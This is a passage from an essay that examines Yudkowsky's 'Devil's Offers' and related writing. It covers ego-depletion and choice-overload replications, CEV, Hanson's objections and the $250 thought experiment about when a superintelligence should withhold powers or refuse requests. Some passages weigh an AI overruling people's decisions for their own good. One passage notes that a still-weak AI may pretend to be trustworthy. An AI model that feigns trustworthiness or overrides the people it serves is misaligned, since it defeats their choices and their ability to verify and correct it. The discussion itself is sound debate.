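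The experimenters, though, had put the cookies in front of the radish eaters and forbidden them to eat any. That resembles knowing a superintelligence could give you a kit but won't at least as much as it resembles being offered one and refusing it. If the result were solid, it would count against openly withholding the kit as well as against offering it.

It has not proved solid. The theory behind it was that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using some leaves less for the next task. An early meta-analysis of 198 comparisons found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. But later researchers found strong signs that journals had favoured positive results, according to the review article *Cognitive Reserve?* (2024). When they corrected for this with one statistical method, the effect disappeared and even reversed.

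For *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) then ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easy or complicated rules, then did a reaction-time task. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In a commentary of the same title, Dang (2016) objected that the crossing-out task may not have been tiring enough. In the original version, people first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it.

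*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) restored that step. Twenty of its 36 laboratories used it, followed by puzzles that were mostly unsolvable, as in 1998. The others had people write a story, without the letters A and N in the harder condition, and then answer questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. The laboratories tested 3,531 people, of whom 2,461 remained after the planned exclusions. Among those, the effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. If you picked one person at random from each group, the rested person would do better about 52 times in 100 with an effect of that size, and about 67 times with an effect of 0.62.

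A small effect may still exist. In the puzzle laboratories, the tired group gave up slightly sooner, by 0.15 standard deviations. When Vohs and colleagues put the excluded people back in, the overall effect was a statistically significant 0.08. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which used different tasks in 12 laboratories, reported an effect of 0.10. These large replications didn't tempt anyone with food and measured only minutes of effort, so they can't rule out that resisting temptation for centuries would wear people down. But the dramatic cookie result is no longer good evidence that it would.

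Research on large menus has had a similar history. In the best-known study, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. In another experiment, people choosing from 30 chocolates rated the one they picked 5.5 out of 7, and people choosing from 6 rated theirs 6.3.

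*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02, practically zero. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. But the results varied widely across the 50 experiments. People who already knew what they liked tended to do better with more options, while some experiments with unfamiliar goods found substantial overload.

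Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman disputed this analysis in the same issue of the journal, and Scheibehenne and colleagues answered them in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010)*. In 2015 the critics published their own meta-analysis and found that overload depends on how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences and what they are trying to achieve by choosing. Yudkowsky's worry could still apply, because choosing a new mind would be complex and unfamiliar, but the findings don't support a general rule that more options make people unhappier.

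### What the argument loses

These results weaken *Harmful Options* more than "Devil's Offers", which never mentions cookies or menus. The main danger in the later post is that someone will eventually accept a ruinous offer, and the lapse calculation needs only a tiny chance of that, repeated many times. If resisting temptation doesn't wear people down, their chance of yielding may not rise over the years, but most of them can yield eventually even if it doesn't.

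The complaint that lifelong vigilance would be unpleasant also still stands, since it concerns people's feelings rather than their performance. Vohs and colleagues found that people given the harder task rated their frustration at 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the others, even though their later performance hardly suffered. Crossing out letters is annoying in its own way, so this is only weak evidence about vigilance.

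In Yudkowsky's example of a computer game with an always-visible shortcut, the shortcut spoils the game by making the player's effort seem pointless. This doesn't depend on tiredness or the number of options, so neither line of research tests it. One reader recognised the feeling from *Skyrim*, which lets players change the difficulty at any time. He found the game more satisfying on a hard setting, but was tempted to lower the difficulty after every hard battle. A guardian who blocked the shortcut wouldn't necessarily restore the fun, because the player would still know it was there.

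For people with a good guardian, the case for withholding rests mostly on that loss of meaning, and the evidence for it is anecdotal. The case is much stronger for people who would never appoint a guardian. Safeguards that are on by default and take years to switch off would protect many of them, though someone as proud as Phaethon might wait out the years.

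## The genie and the gift of $250: who decides, and what kind of future results

If someone as proud as Phaethon waits out every delay and still asks for the surgery, a superintelligence must either obey him or refuse. Yudkowsky had considered a similar choice in his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is his proposal that a superintelligence act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better. He began with Fred, who asks for the wrong box.

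### Fred and the genie

Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's decision and said his volition was for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, or hand him box B. The helper could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into it, or let Fred be disappointed so that he takes more care next time. Burning box A is closest to what "Devil's Offers" recommends, because it removes the bad option without deceiving anybody.

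Yudkowsky gave several reasons why handing over box A would not help Fred. Fred would be disappointed and would later wish he had chosen differently. He also picked box A only because he guessed wrong, and would have picked box B if he had known the facts. These reasons all apply in Fred's case, but they may not all apply in Helion's. A man who deletes his own judgement in a rage may never feel disappointment or regret, because he has destroyed what he would need to feel them. Predicted regret therefore can't identify the worst of the devil's offers. A superintelligence would have to ask what the man would have chosen beforehand if he had understood the consequences.

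Fred also gets the genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it, because he indignantly orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet". In 2008 he called it "suicide by genie bottle" instead, which puts more of the blame on the person who wishes. The practical problem was that one mistake is fatal if people can ignore a machine's "No", as he had also argued with Cameron.

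The comparison with murder is persuasive largely because Fred is ignorant. He is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, so he could hardly follow the genie's explanation even if he listened. If a neurosurgeon understood every step of the warning and still wanted the operation, a genie that obeyed her would seem less like a murderer and more like a doctor who reluctantly respects a patient's choice.

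### Why a "no" needs less agreement

Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other as the genie should treat Fred. He thought a friend should act on your volition only as far as you would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests.

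Today's AI systems belong with the humans on this question. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Models must respect firm safety boundaries, but they should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In a passage quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat a decision it predicts they will eventually make as one they have already made. Within the safety boundaries, this is roughly the genie that warns and then obeys. But Yudkowsky was imagining a trustworthy superintelligence, which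 no present system is. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully meet even the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Even a superintelligence should be more cautious the further it goes beyond what people now want. Yudkowsky called this gap distance. A volition is at short distance if you would agree with it as soon as someone explained it, and at medium distance if you would first need a long education. At long distance, you couldn't make sense of it. He thought the case for making people do something should weaken much faster with distance than the case for stopping something.

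He imagined an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures closes off more possibilities than ruling out a narrow range does.

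This rule seems to support withholding dangerous powers, since refusing to supply something is a way of saying no. But saving the cheesecakes means restraining people as well as the machine, so the same rule could also support a ban on home-built neurosurgery kits. "Devil's Offers" is the source of the idea that a superintelligence should prefer withholding to forbidding.

Two days after writing the rule, Yudkowsky demoted it to a list of features that might make the world a nice place to live, which humanity could adopt or reject. He worried that if the initial system made it too hard to agree on big changes, humanity might never escape the programmers' mistakes.

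### Whether to trust it

"Devil's Offers" adds an argument about trust, using the example of a man who drives because he is afraid of flying. Yudkowsky suggested that if people want control only because it feels safer, a superintelligence may not be helping them by offering "the option of driving".

One reader doubted that control was the real issue, since such people should also be scared of riding in a car that someone else drives. Another objected that the statistics include drivers who are drunk, reckless or falling asleep, and thought that avoiding such drivers cuts the risk to about a tenth. A careful driver should still fly if driving is normally more than ten times as dangerous as flying, but the reader was right that an average can mislead an unusual person. A superintelligence might know each person's odds, which would make its advice much better than a statistic.

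Yudkowsky thought people's experience of government would make them trust a superintelligence too little. Governments consist of people who are as foolish as everyone else, have less at stake in the results, and can be corrupted by power. A benevolent superintelligence would lack the mental machinery that makes power corrupting, would not easily make certain kinds of mistakes, and would have motives that strongly overlap with people's interests. He asked whether it would be wise to second-guess such a mind's choice of "who it thinks should decide". It might well leave most decisions to people, but they would be making them with its permission.

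The comparison with flying leaves out why passengers can reasonably trust an airline. Millions of flights have landed safely, and the pilot is on board too. The first superintelligence would have no such record, and it might survive a disaster that ruined everyone else. If having little at stake is a reason to distrust governments, it is also a reason to distrust a machine. Yudkowsky has to answer that this machine cares about people, but they would still need to find out whether it does.

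Yudkowsky said that we obviously shouldn't trust every agent that claims to be trustworthy, especially one weak enough to need our goodwill. A superintelligence at full strength might have no reason to pretend. But people must decide whether to trust it before it gets that strong, while it still has a reason to pretend, and they may be unable to reverse the decision later.

Yudkowsky thought benevolence would be hard to achieve and hard to verify. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, published earlier the same month, he expected that a rapidly self-improving AI would end up unfriendly by default, and said that testing alone could not guarantee that programmers had given an AI the right values. In 2004 he had suggested that, before the programmers gave up control, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he was sure that something about even a very good future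 would horrify people today, so a judge could easily reject a good future.

Yudkowsky's claim about withholding applies only if the superintelligence is benevolent. You can agree that a benevolent superintelligence may refuse to offer certain powers and still disbelieve any particular machine that says it is refusing for your own good.

### Hanson and the god to rule us all

The sceptic who questioned the point of Fun Theory was Robin Hanson, an economist who founded Overcoming Bias and had been debating AI with Yudkowsky there. Hanson complained that the reply to every disagreement would be that the machine knows better. He also considered that the guesses might matter, because Yudkowsky might choose a design according to how well its verdicts matched his own moral intuitions. In that case, Hanson said, everyone else had good reason to worry about those intuitions.

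Yudkowsky's reply under the post explained why he thought guessing was useful, but did not answer this worry. He had already addressed it in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he said programmers must not build their personal values into the AI. He wanted it to work out what humanity would want on reflection and rewrite itself accordingly. He imagined a beneficial superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish when no longer needed, but said he was not allowed to program even that. He called himself strongly individualistic, and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

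The programmers would still have some influence. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought they could reject a design if they disliked the result, and should have about three tries. He put this at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Choosing among three futures for the whole human race would give a small team a great deal of power, even though 1.6 bits is little information.

Hanson also thought that "Devil's Offers" strengthened the image of "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky had rejected that description two weeks earlier, saying his scenario deserved it only if the fact that people age and die is already "a malevolent God to rule us all". Hanson replied that wanting a machine to carry out humanity's combined wishes was still Yudkowsky's own wish, however abstract. He argued that many people would not be grateful and would see the attempt to build it as an act of war against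 them. Yudkowsky answered that a person who chooses to share a pie fairly does show a wish for fairness, but still behaves better than one who takes it all. That is a good defence of his motives, but people can still object to a fair division if nobody asked them first.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky said that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He also thought that arguing with your own extrapolated volition would be silly, and that the system would harm people if it argued with them or even showed its reasoning. He wanted it to "shut up and help". This is unsatisfying for someone who can't get a neurosurgery kit, because without reasons it is hard to tell a kind refusal from a self-serving one.

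Yudkowsky expected the arrangement to be temporary. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could settle matters by voting directly. He preferred to start with everyone's combined volition because it could later give each person separate control. If the system began with separate control, he thought, people could never correct the programmers' rules for how individuals affect one another.

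*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, aims at a messy world where many actors pursue different goals, and doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. Without one, there may be no single answer to which powers are too dangerous to offer. One community might want to live in a perfectly realistic virtual world that another would regard as ruin. People would be more likely to agree about extreme cases, such as deleting your own judgement in a fit of anger.

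### The gift of $250

Too much help can be harmful even when it is trustworthy. In *Free to Optimize*, about a week after "Devil's Offers", Yudkowsky noted that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong. Help can be so powerful that a person's choices no longer affect the outcome, or seem so reliable that people stop trying.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that ensures you end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. You appear to have made 99.975 percent of the money yourself. But if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. He contrasted this with an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn what you can.

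| Your own earnings | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, you end up with $1,000,000 however much of it you earn yourself. With the flat gift, you end up with $1,000,000 plus whatever you earn. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet Yudkowsky thought it interfered less with your life, because every dollar you earned would make you a dollar richer.

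The natural objection is that the first AI hands over its $250 and leaves, so if you then stopped working, you would have only $250. Yudkowsky's reply relies on Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a smaller sum in another box. People who take only the closed box reason that if they were going to choose differently, the predictor would have foreseen it. Likewise, if you were going to stop working, the AI would have given you more than $250.

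He noticed the odd consequence that an AI might give you the flat million precisely because it wanted you to end up with $1,999,750. The gift would be the same, but the AI would again have fixed the outcome in advance. You seem to care about how the AI decided as well as what it did. One reader suggested that a clearer test is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Another added that the difference in results should be proportional to the difference in your actions.

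By this test, a genie that blocks every ruinous wish resembles the AI that tops up your earnings. Fred ends up unharmed however carelessly he wishes, so he gains nothing by being careful. A world where nobody gets a genie is more like the flat gift, because it makes everyone safer and people's own care still affects how well they do. So *Free to Optimize* supports a general policy of withholding dangerous powers better than it supports a machine that judges each person's requests.

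### Rules that work like gravity

Yudkowsky wanted help to take the form of better rules for the world, stable and understandable enough for people to use for their own purposes. He was impressed to learn that judges follow precedent to make the law predictable, so that people can plan. He had previously thought they did it out of respect for the past. Gravity is also predictable. People know it doesn't adapt itself to individuals, so they learn how it works and design their aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to it to ignore the planes.

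*31 Laws of Fun* has two entries drawn from "Devil's Offers". One warns against constantly offering people dangerous temptations, such as a completely realistic virtual world or very addictive drugs, and the other is the advice about locks. Neither repeats the argument that people should trust a superintelligence's judgement. The entry drawn from *Free to Optimize* recommends stable rules that apply equally to everyone, so that a good future depends on choosing the rules well at the start rather than on adjusting individual lives.

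Withholding fits this preference if the rule is simple. "No machine will edit your brain for you" is easy to learn and plan around. A ban on textbooks fits badly, because somebody would have to keep checking what people write and tell each other. A lock could work if the superintelligence set its difficulty once. But if it kept making the lock harder whenever someone was about to succeed, nobody's work would matter, just as with the top-up.

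A reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that improved rules could be simple enough, because the things people want rules about have no simple physical definition and applying the rules might take intelligence. People could then end up living under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. Yudkowsky replied that rules only have to be easy for people to predict. Judges reason in complicated ways, but other people can predict their decisions because their own reasoning is similar. He admitted that beings smarter than humans would be harder to predict. People could probably guess that a superintelligence would withhold an instantly addictive drug, but not whether it would withhold a small change to their ambition.

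A later LessWrong post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, argues that a superintelligence need not make human decisions unnecessary, any more than the laws of physics do. It proposes considering all the lives a person might lead, discarding those where something rewrites their mind, and treating what they decide in the rest as their own decisions. On this view, a man who had deleted his own judgement could not refuse a cure on behalf of the person he used to be. A commenter thought the post missed the real danger, which was that people would defer to the AI and stop developing skills such as controlling their short-term urges. Withholding has a similar problem, because someone who has never faced a serious temptation may have little self-control when she finishes building her neurosurgery kit.

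One reader of "Devil's Offers" asked why parents in such a future would keep having children so prone to bad choices. Reluctance to alter an existing person by force is understandable, but new people could be steadier from the start. Yudkowsky's general advice was to try changing the environment before changing minds, since changing minds is harder and raises more ethical problems. That advice is sensible for people who already exist but less convincing for future children, because parents who can choose a child's temperament are also making a choice if they leave it to chance.
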